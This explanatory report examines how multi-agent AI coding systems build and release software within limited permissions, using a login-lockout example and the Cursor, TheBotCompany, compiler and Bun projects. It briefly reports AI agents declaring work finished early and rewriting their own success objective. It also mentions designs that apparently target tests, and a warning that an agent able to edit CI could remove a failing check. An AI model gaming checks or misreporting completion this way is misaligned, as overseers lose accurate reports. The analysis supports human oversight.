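# How far autonomous multi-agent systems can build and deploy production software within limited permissions

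## What does it mean for AI agents to build and deploy production software?

Production software is software that real users and real data depend on, such as a bank's login page, a shop's payment service or a clinic's booking system. Someone has to write a working program, put it into live use and keep it running. In some organisations, AI agents now write much of the code. A few organisations go further and run standing pipelines, often called software factories, in which agents also handle part of the release. How much of this work agents can take on depends partly on their abilities and partly on what people allow them to access or change.

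An agent, in this setting, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads some text (a request, a few source files, the error message from its last attempt) and produces an instruction, such as a command to run a test. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the command and feeds the result back, and the loop repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". The model alone only produces text, so anything an agent does to a file or a server goes through the harness, which can enforce permissions by blocking actions.

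A multi-agent system puts several agents on one project, each with its own context and often its own role. An orchestrator, which may be a plain program or another agent, decides which agent runs next and what it works on. The agents work from a specification, a written statement of what the software must do, and they need a way to check whether the software meets it. An oracle is anything that does this check automatically, such as a test suite or an old program whose answers the new one must match. Without an oracle, a person has to check the software.

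Agents also need access to systems, which they get through credentials such as keys, tokens or passwords. The usual rule for granting credentials is least privilege, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as restricting access to the minimum that the assigned task requires. The definition covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that describes an agent fairly well.

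### One small change, from request to release

Suppose a company wants its login page to lock an account after five wrong passwords. This is an ordinary feature. NIST requires services that follow its guidelines to limit failed attempts on each account, and OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing website security, gives five to ten attempts as the typical threshold.

The one-sentence request leaves out most of what matters, including whether a correct password resets the count and whether five failures spread over a year count. OWASP's guide also raises the question of how a locked account is reopened. An administrator can do it, which is safest but takes staff time, or the lock can expire after a wait. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes one that this feature can introduce, in which an attacker locks out the real owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. An agent could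 find these gaps and draft a fuller specification with permission only to read the request and the code. Choosing among the answers is a business decision about how many locked-out customers the company will tolerate for each break-in it stops.

Planning needs no further access. An orchestrator might split the job into a new database field that counts failures, a check in the login code, a message for the locked-out user, and tests.

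Writing the code is the first step that changes anything. The coding agent needs to edit its own copy of the codebase (a branch) and run commands. It should do both inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. It can work with a database of ten invented users, so it does not need the real accounts database or any credential that opens it.

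The tests run in the same sandbox. An agent might write one that enters five wrong passwords and then checks that the right one fails too, and another that checks that a success after four failures resets the count to zero. These tests are a decent check on what the specification covered, but on nothing else. A test that accounts lock after five failures will pass even if the design lets a stranger lock out every customer. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* states that no automatic check can establish correctness if the person never made clear what they wanted, and that teams relying on AI-written tests trust them more than they should.

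The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for checks and review before it joins the shared codebase. For this it needs a credential on the code-hosting service. Continuous integration (CI) builds and tests the proposal automatically. A second agent can review it, with permission to read the changed lines, run analysis tools and draft comments. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, work through just such a reviewer, and their policy forbids it to merge anything, to modify protected branches or to alter the CI configuration. The last ban is easy to overlook. An agent that can edit the checks can also remove the one that its change fails. (They also conclude that reviewing of this routine kind doesn't justify an agent at all, and that a prompted model in a fixed pipeline would do.)

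Merging adds the change to the shared codebase and creates a new revision, an exact version of the code with its own commit identifier. It requires only a single permission on the main branch, but every other agent and engineer now builds on the lockout, including any mistakes in it. The lockout is not yet visible to customers.

Next, an agent deploys the revision to a test environment, a separate copy of the service without real customers. The agent needs credentials for that environment and permission to alter its database, because the new field has to exist before the new code uses it. It can then open the page in a browser and enter a wrong password five times to check how the service responds.

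The next step is production, where a canary release gives the new version a small share of live traffic and widens the share only if the measurements stay healthy. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance on running large services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, which produces an overall error rate of 1%. An agent in charge of this step needs authority to split live traffic and read live measurements.

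It also needs the right measurements, and the login page shows how easy it is to pick the wrong ones. To keep users' own mistakes out of the comparison, Google suggests that teams can often leave out responses with 400-level codes, which web servers use for requests they reject, and add separate probes to cover the gap. A refused login commonly returns one of these codes. If an agent left them out but didn't add the probes, a canary that locks people out after one wrong password could look healthy to it. *Canary Release*, also on Fowler's site, lists running several versions at once as a drawback. A customer whose first three failed logins reach the new version and whose next three reach the old one has failed six times without being locked out.

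Full release extends the same authority to the remaining 95% of traffic. Rollback, which returns the service to its previous version, also needs that authority. An agent that can release but not roll back can cause an outage it cannot end.

### What production asks beyond a working program

Code that works on a laptop can fail in production. Google reports that new code or configuration triggers most of its incidents, and that some defects appear only under real traffic because no test environment matches production exactly.

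Real data is one reason. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give an example of a change about as small as the lockout. A shop marks each order "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" covers both customers who changed their minds and payments that timed out. The shop wants a third status, "expired", for the timeouts. Agents can quickly add the new value throughout the code, but that leaves open whether the old records show which kind of cancellation each one was, what happens if a payment succeeds just after its order has expired, and what an older client program does with a value it has no code for. Somebody must also accept whatever risk is left after testing, and Wang and Liu argue that doing the work doesn't give an agent the authority to accept it.

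The lockout could go wrong in the same way. Instead of adding a field, the coding agent might reuse the "disabled" mark that the company already puts on closed accounts. Every test could pass, and a bug could still lock four thousand customers out in production. If the team then rolled back, the old code would keep refusing those customers because their accounts would still be marked "disabled", and the database would no longer show which accounts the company had closed on purpose. Rollback restores the program but not the data, and it cannot recall the emails that told those customers someone was attacking their accounts.

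The service also has to keep running during this work, since people log in during the database change and the company can rarely close the site for an afternoon. The code has to keep working after later changes too. When the company adds a phone app next year, whoever builds it (a person or another agent) has to discover that the lockout exists and must apply to the app.

The first multi-agent coding systems did not have to meet these demands. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cast language models as the chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester of an imaginary software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) used five similar roles that exchanged documents instead of chat messages. A ChatDev run averaged 148 seconds and produced 144 lines of code, while MetaGPT, on its own tasks, took 541 seconds to produce 251 lines. Each run was a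 single session that ended with generated code, and Qian and colleagues thought the method better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications. By 2026, agents could work for hours in a lasting codebase, start the application and read its logs. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, none written by hand, which grew over five months through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Human review is optional there, and agents often merge their own changes. Lopopolo cautions against assuming that this carries over to other codebases without similar investment in tooling, and says nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase stays over years.

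### Five rungs of authority

People can give agents authority over a change in stages. Each stage can have a gate, which is a condition the change must meet before it moves on.

1. **Propose.** Agents write the change and open a pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it. A bad proposal wastes a reviewer's time.
2. **Merge.** Agents put the change into the shared codebase once it passes its gates. A mistake now reaches everyone who builds on that code.
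3. **Release to a test environment.** Agents deploy the revision where no real customer can meet it. A mistake can break the test service and hold up other people's work.
4. **Release to production.** Agents run the canary and widen it. Customers and their data bear the mistakes.
5. **Repair production.** Agents detect a live fault and roll back, or write and release a fix, without waiting for a person. They may have to do it with partial information while the damage continues.

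Other scales divide autonomy differently. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses six levels, from autocomplete to agents that start maintenance work on their own. Its level for unattended agents covers both an agent that submits a pull request and one that deploys a finished app. That is too coarse here, because most of the steps that matter fall between those two. The paper also notes that a level describes how people use an agent, so the same product can be at a low level in one team and a high one in another. This applies to any such scale. At the top level of *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), the system opens its own issues, assigns agents to them, merges the results and rolls back failures, but high-risk parts of the code still go to a person, however confident the AI is.

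The right rung also depends on the change. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting autonomy for one class of task at a time and withdrawing it automatically when measurements get worse. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) scores each gate 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a change counts as production output only if it passes every gate that its class requires. A documentation edit might face two gates and an authentication change many more. The lockout may be thirty lines long, but it belongs with the authentication changes because it controls who gets into an account.

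A system can perform well at one level of this work and be untested at the next. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) found large-scale data on how agents contribute code but no comparable evidence on how they govern releases. The paper distinguishes acting inside a pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from changing the pipeline's rules, such as its approval gates and rollback thresholds. No system it examined let agents change the rules without human approval. Lopopolo's account seems to conflict with this finding, because agents there write the CI configuration and release tooling in a repository where no pull request requires a human reviewer. But the account covers one internal product and doesn't say whether those files get extra care.

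Progress seems to slow at the later stages, closer to release. Bhati cites an analysis by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting service. They estimate that adopting AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (recorded code changes) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about how organisations expand agents' permissions. An agent might start with permission to write patches, then gain permission to edit the files that define the pipeline, and later the thresholds that decide when a release goes ahead. Each extension looks reasonable when someone grants it, but together they can shift control of releases from people to agents without anyone deciding that it should.

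## How do several agents divide and coordinate the work?

One agent could make the lockout change by itself. The request, the affected code and the test results all fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, but the code of a web browser doesn't.

In *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes trying to have one agent build a browser. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write a detailed plan and then kept telling it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, announced success long before it was close, and got stuck on complicated details.

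In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), Lin later conjectured that a large task is structured like a tree, with the goal at the root and small units of work at the leaves. Under this explanation, a lone agent has to hold the goal, its current position and the code in front of it in one context. It can lose track of the goal while concentrating on the code, or write worse code while keeping track of the goal. This fits what Lin saw.

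A harness can extend a run beyond one agent's context limit through compaction or a reset. In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a reset, a new agent starts with an empty context and a handoff document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit. Compaction alone did not fix this. Resets did, but they took more time and used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that companies charge for). After a reset, the new agent has only what the previous one wrote down, so even a long single-agent run has some of the problems of a team.

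Speed is the other reason to add agents. Lin judged that one agent would take too long to build a full browser, and he wanted to know whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times the useful work.

Adding agents usually helps less than their number suggests, because they have to find out what the others are doing. A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 agents make 6 pairs, 8 make 28 and 16 make 120. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file accesses in 1,902 runs of small Python tasks, with teams of up to sixteen. As teams grew, direct messages at first increased at close to this quadratic rate, mostly because agents introduced themselves to each other at the start of a run. The growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents switched to broadcasts. Idle agents sent the most messages. When eight agents worked from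 a specification with only four parts, the four without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

Coordination can also take up much of a project's commit history. The programmer kiankyars (2026) had six agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, and 84 of their 154 commits were only for claiming tasks or managing locks.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

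*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Lin wrote in January 2026, describes Cursor's first multi-agent design, in which every agent had the same role. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status there. A lock, which lets only one agent write at a time, was used to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

Agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and some failed while holding it. Others edited the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three.

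Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which any agent can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still made mostly small, safe edits. A large change was more likely to collide with another agent's, and no agent was responsible for a hard problem or a complete feature. The agents kept working for long periods without making progress on the project.

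The next design gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the codebase, wrote tasks and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, finished it and pushed the result without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started fresh.

That solved most of the coordination trouble, but Lin's follow-up post describes several versions that did not last. One had a single planner, a lead agent called the executor, and workers under the executor, and it was only as fast as its slowest worker. Cursor then let the executor do the planning too, so it had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review code and merge it. The executor began to sleep at random, do the work itself and declare the project finished early. Cursor also removed an integrator agent, which checked all work before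 it was merged, because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. It removed the judge because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

In the version that remained, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can delegate part of the project to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the codebase, has no information about the larger system and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it writes one handoff note with its results, its concerns and any departures from the plan, and the harness delivers the note to the planner that requested the task.

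### What the browser showed

Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of browser code across about 1,000 files in close to a week. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and says the system needed no intervention once it started.

Outsiders soon noticed that the project's CI was failing and that its repository had no build instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found that Cursor had added instructions by 19 January, and he got the browser to run. Google's home page was mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon. His own blog was legible but showed a closing quotation mark several times over. He was impressed, though he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome soon. (Lin later told Willison that about 2,000 agents had been running at the peak, some 300 to a machine.)

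Cursor itself claimed little more than this. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", and one of its engineers told Fortune that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. In the Fortune article, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) concluded that such swarms were not ready for business use because of their bugs, cost and open security questions.

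The failing CI was probably related to Cursor's requirements for merging. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, one small error could stop the whole system. Many agents would leave their tasks to fix the same error and get in each other's way. So Cursor let agents merge code with errors in it and relied on other agents to fix them. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests that a release would need a separate clean branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and fixes what is broken. The browser agents therefore had full authority to merge, with almost no checks on their code. That is tolerable for a research project with no users, but it makes a million merged lines weak evidence of how much usable software the swarm produced.

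Lin attributes other faults to his own instructions. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser, which he blames on the specification. Agents told to implement web standards spent effort on obscure features and neglected speed until he explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits.

### The redesigned swarm

In July 2026 Cursor reported testing a rebuilt swarm of agents on a task that the old swarm had struggled with. The agents had to write a version of SQLite in Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, without access to the source code, the tests or the internet. Cursor graded the result on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents about the suite.

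Most of the changes deal with conflicts between agents' work. Under the old design, two planners unaware of each other could each design the same component. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two sub-planners face the same question, and agents record the decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. If too many agents add to one file, a worker can flag it, and the system blocks new commits to it until an outside agent has split it up. Workers may also break core code on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why. Agents whose code then fails to compile find the comment and adapt.

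Cursor ran both swarms with the same models for the same length of time. After four hours, the new swarm's runs had passed between 73% and 85% of the test suite, and the old swarm's had passed between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new swarm later reached 100%.

The swarms' behaviour differed more than their scores suggest. Lin reports that with the Grok 4.5 model, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace. It ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours. One file in the old run had 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole suite, the new one with 9,908 lines of engine code and the old one with 64,305. This makes the browser's commit and line counts look less impressive, since a badly coordinated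 swarm also produces many commits and lines of code.

Separating the roles also saved money. The four new configurations cost between $1,339 and $10,565. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and the workers used Composer 2.5, a less expensive model. Those workers cost $411, compared with $9,373 for the workers in the configuration where GPT-5.5 filled both roles. Lin thinks that few moments in a large project need the best model, and that a cheaper one can carry out a task once the planner has removed the ambiguity.

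Cursor was testing its own system and had not examined the resulting database in depth when it published. It left out GPT-5.6 Sol because that model went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts, so the design doesn't automatically transfer from one model to another. A more important limitation is that Cursor compared one swarm with another, which doesn't show whether several agents are worth having. It also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but graded those runs only informally. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives their costs as $5,153 and $20,057. Lin's wording doesn't make clear whether each was a single agent or a swarm with one model in every role.

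### TheBotCompany

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TheBotCompany*, describe an open-source system that is easier to state exactly. It has three permanent manager agents, named Athena, Ares and Apollo, and an orchestrator that is an ordinary program. The orchestrator repeats three phases:

1. Strategy. Athena reads the specification, the code, the open issues and any earlier rejections. It then defines one milestone and gives it a budget of cycles.
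2. Execution. In each cycle Ares lists workers and tasks, and the orchestrator runs the workers one after another. Ares claims completion when it judges the milestone done. If the budget runs out before that, control returns to Athena.
3. Verification. Apollo checks the claim and either passes it or rejects it with written reasons. After a pass, Athena plans the next milestone. After a rejection, Ares gets those reasons and half the previous budget, rounded down. When the budget reaches zero, the milestone has failed and Athena plans again.

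Suppose Athena gives a milestone 8 cycles. Each time Apollo rejects the result, Ares gets half as many cycles as before to fix it, rounded down, so 4, then 2, then 1. A fourth rejection leaves 0 cycles and ends the attempt. The milestone therefore gets at most three fix rounds and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 cycles of implementation. In general, a budget of b cycles allows at most log₂ b fix rounds, rounded down, and fewer than 2b cycles in total. Lyu and colleagues borrowed the rule from how network software spaces out retries, and they don't claim it is the best.

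Managers hire workers by writing skill files. Each file lists the worker's role, manager, model and permitted tools, along with conventions and known pitfalls. The manager can rewrite the file or retire the worker as the project changes, and it controls what the worker can see. A worker in "blind" mode has no access to the issue board. Apollo can use this mode to have a feature tested by a worker that hasn't read the developers' account of it.

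Lyu and colleagues ran four projects, each from a specification of 20 to 80 words, and gave no further instructions.

| Project | Milestones | Cycles | Hours | Cost | Verifier rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 12 | 105 | 49.1 | $527 | 5.3% of 19 |
| Database engine in Python | 4 | 17 | 2.6 | $33 | none of 4 |
| LaTeX typesetting compiler in Rust | 95 | 392 | 62.9 | $700 | 18.6% of 97 |
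| Python interpreter in C++ | 53 | 102 | 27.8 | $261 | none of 27 |
| Total | 164 | 616 | 142 | $1,521 | |

The database and the interpreter had exact tests, and the verifier, Apollo, rejected nothing on either. Presumably the workers could run the same tests before claiming completion, which left Apollo few errors to find. The simulator and the typesetting compiler were instead measured by degree, using timing error and visual similarity respectively, and Apollo caught changes that made the software worse. A separate verifier therefore seems most useful where no exact test exists, but its verdicts are also hardest for others to check in those cases.

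The specification for the typesetting project asked for "binary identical PDF". Athena, one of the agents, judged that impossible and, at milestone 29, set up a comparison that counted the pixels matching an existing program's output. The project ended at 99.21% average similarity. The substitute was sensible, and a user might well have accepted it. However, Lyu and colleagues write that every project reached its primary quality objective, without the qualification that Athena had written the objective for this one.

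The budget rule also has a gap. It limits attempts at each milestone, so a planner can retry a failed idea under a new one. At milestone 92, Athena proposed a layout change close to some that had already failed. The change passed Apollo's unit tests, and Athena noticed only in the next planning cycle that similarity had dropped. It then ordered a revert. At milestone 95, Athena proposed the same kind of change with a different spacing value, and this time Apollo rejected it. The halving rule doesn't prevent a planner from doing this indefinitely. The ultimate limit is the user's cap on spending in any 24 hours, which only slows the project down.

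### When several agents beat one

Lyu and colleagues also compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running alone on the same model. They used the five hardest problems in ProjDevBench, a benchmark in which an agent builds a whole program from its requirements and submits it to a server for testing. The maximum test score is 80.

| Problem | TheBotCompany | Claude Code | Difference |
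|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 48.0 | 0.0 | +48.0 |
| P4 | 61.4 | 68.2 | −6.8 |
| P15 | 71.1 | 62.2 | +8.9 |
| P16 | 62.9 | 80.0 | −17.1 |
| P17 | 22.4 | 7.5 | +14.9 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 43.6 | +9.6 |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the 9.6-point gain directly to coordination, which seems too strong a claim. The whole gain comes from problem P3, and on the other four problems both systems average about 54.5. Each result comes from a single run. TheBotCompany used 65% more output tokens per submission on average, may have made a different number of submissions, and worked on P16 for nine days. A fair test would give a single agent the same tokens, time and number of attempts. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and newer models working alone may do better on the problems where it scored near zero.

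The individual results are more informative than the mean. P16 has a short, self-contained solution, which Claude Code found in every configuration tested. TheBotCompany broke the problem into milestones and added unnecessary layers. On P4 it spent about 120 cycles late in the run on a bug it could not fix. P3 and P17 seem to need repeated exploration, and the persistent plan and outside checks helped on both. Since the workers run one at a time, parallel speed cannot explain the gains. This fits Lin's suspicion that swarms benefit mainly from giving each agent a small, clean context.

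*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) found a similar split in a larger comparison of 180 agent configurations tested by Google. Using several agents helped a great deal on tasks with parallel parts and did harm on sequential ones. *AgentRadio* (2026), a paper on collaboration among agents, summarizes a later version with 260 configurations. In financial research, a central orchestrator improved on a single agent by 80.8%. In planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did between 39% and 70% worse. Once a single agent got more than about 45% of the answers right, adding agents could lower the score. The finance and Minecraft results come from outside software, so the exact threshold may not apply to software. If a similar one does, each better model moves more tasks into the range where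 one agent is enough, and teams remain useful mainly for larger projects.

Two agents can also do worse than one on ordinary programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents adding separate features to the same open-source library. The agents worked in isolated copies and could message each other, and the researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

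Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but they made no significant difference to success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their functions would use. Khatua and colleagues had chosen overlapping features, and the pairs had no planner. A planner that saw the overlap could have given both features to one worker, so these results are stronger evidence against teams of equals than against Cursor's later design.

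The two agents in *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) seem to have needed a common decision before they started. Each wrote some of the methods of a Python class without seeing the code that sets up the class's shared data. One was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which are incompatible. With a full specification, the pair's code passed 58% of the tests, against 89% for a single agent that could see the shared code. With only the names and inputs of the methods, the pair's code passed 25% and the single agent's 56%. Because the setup put the pair at a disadvantage, the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary teams. More usefully, the study found that the pair's result rose to 89% when a third agent merged the badly specified pieces using the full specification. Also giving that agent a list of the conflicts between the pieces did not improve the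 result.

Naming a leader is not enough either. When Destefanis and Aste told one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator, they found no reliable gain in success, and the other agents did not send it more messages. Cursor had a different experience with a hierarchy, but its harness enforces the roles, which a prompt alone does not do. Cursor's workers cannot contact each other, and its planners write no code. Destefanis and Aste did find that requiring eight agents to coordinate through shared files cut output tokens by about 42% on a task with many messages. The same rule added cost on a task where files already carried most of the coordination. Some teams in these runs read the hidden tests used to grade them, so the researchers repeated the key conditions in a sealed environment, where both findings held.

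Designers often divide code review among specialist agents too, for example one for security and one for readability. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared such systems with single agents at writing review comments and revising code. The single agents did about as well and sometimes better. This counts against splitting up the review, but not against having a reviewer separate from the coder.

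### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks and identified fourteen kinds of failure in three groups. They then used these categories to label about 1,600 recorded runs, mostly with a model. About 44% of the failures involved specification and system design, 32% involved misalignment between agents (such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification), and 24% involved checking the result.

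The 44% covers more than vague instructions. It also includes agents that disobey their instructions, repeat finished steps, lose the conversation history or don't recognise when to stop. A better specification would not prevent all of these, so the figure doesn't prove, as people often claim, that vague instructions are the main problem. Agostino and D'Souza (2026), for instance, conclude from it in *Herding CATs* that underspecification causes more breakdowns than the models' abilities do. The models behind the 44% were also older and weaker than those in Cursor's 2026 runs, so the percentages may have shifted.

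Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a narrower activity, debating a question over several rounds. Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of 3,211 failed debates and made a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. Successful debates also contained errors (91.2% of a sample had at least one), so the presence of errors alone did not distinguish failure from success. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and correct minority answers were lost more often. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Only some of the tasks involved code, and all the debating agents ran on open-weight models, but the result fits the programming experiments in that an extra agent helps much more when it brings a test or a fact the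 others lack than when it only adds another opinion.

TheBotCompany's failures look different. Lyu and colleagues counted 31 episodes in their four projects, of which 21 were drops in accuracy or similarity and none was a dispute between workers. This is partly because the workers take turns, so they can't edit the same file at once, but taking turns also slows the project.

Taking turns would not prevent every coordination failure. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or once at the end. The teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, because the decision involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The login page has a similar gap. If one agent writes the lockout check and another writes the password-reset page, neither agent's task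 covers whether resetting the password also unlocks the account.

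## What have such systems finished, and what held them back?

Cursor's browser and database were experiments that nobody planned to put into service, but agents have also finished work that people now use. Three large projects from 2026 have detailed public accounts: a C compiler written from scratch, a rewrite of the JavaScript tool Bun, and a rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent.

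| | C compiler | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A short specification | 535,496 lines of Zig | A TypeScript program |
| Result, in Rust | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Model fees | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| In live use | No | Yes | Yes |

The fees were between 15 and 21 cents per line of code in all three projects. That is a small fraction of what programmers would have cost, so money was not the main obstacle.

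### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a February 2026 article by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini asked for a compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with GCC (the standard free C compiler) and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents.

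Each agent ran in a loop a few lines long. The loop started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waited for it to end, and then started another with the same prompt and an empty context. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. The agents got through nearly 2,000 sessions this way, keeping progress notes for whoever came next. (One agent ended its own loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it.)

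The loop switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so Carlini ran each agent in its own container (a common kind of sandbox) without internet access.

An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with a name like "parse_if_statement" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-control system, rejected the second claim and that agent chose another task. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, pushed its own and deleted the file. Carlini used no orchestrator, and the agents had no other way to communicate.

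Locks had worked badly at Cursor, where agents of equal status had to wait for one shared file. Carlini's agents each locked a single task and moved on if another agent had it, which probably explains much of why locks worked better there. The work was also easy to divide at first, because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one.

Running sixteen agents in parallel stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so together they achieved no more than one agent would have.

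Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. GCC already produced correct machine code for the kernel, so nobody had to write down what that code looks like. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. Suppose GCC compiles 900 of 1,000 files. If the resulting kernel works, the other 100 are fine. If it fails, the harness can compile 50 of those with GCC too and try again, and about seven rounds of halving will isolate a single bad file. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

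Carlini spent most of his own effort on tests and feedback of this sort. He kept test output to a few lines, since pages of it would fill an agent's context. The agents could not judge time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the different agents' samples together covered everything. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones frequently, so he added a CI pipeline with stricter rules about what agents could commit.

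The finished compiler builds a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on three families of processor. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It is still not a replacement for GCC:

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up through a short stage of 16-bit code, which must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so it calls GCC for that stage. Carlini calls this cheating.
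- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, are still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- With every optimisation switched on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with none, although one agent had the job of improving this.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed, because fixes kept breaking things that already worked. These were the limits of Opus 4.6, though. Its predecessor could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Since one model version made that much difference, later models may well get further.

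In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM toolkit behind many current compilers, reviews the code and its history. He is impressed that the agents kept a sensible architecture across a whole system, and compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices look to him like attempts to pass the tests, where a person would have built something more general. He expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thinks its list of reported bugs supports this.

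Lattner also found nothing new in the design. He says Claude had clearly learned from LLVM and GCC in training and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object to this, having learned from GCC himself. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but Claude's earlier training on existing compilers qualifies that description. C compilers are among the most thoroughly documented kinds of program, so the project is weaker evidence about software with few published predecessors, such as one company's unusual billing system.

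### Two rewrites that reached users

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its programmers wrote it in Zig, a language in which they must release memory by hand. They kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by code that released memory twice, too early or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

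*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the whole of Bun into Rust in May. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and wanted to change the program's behaviour as little as possible.

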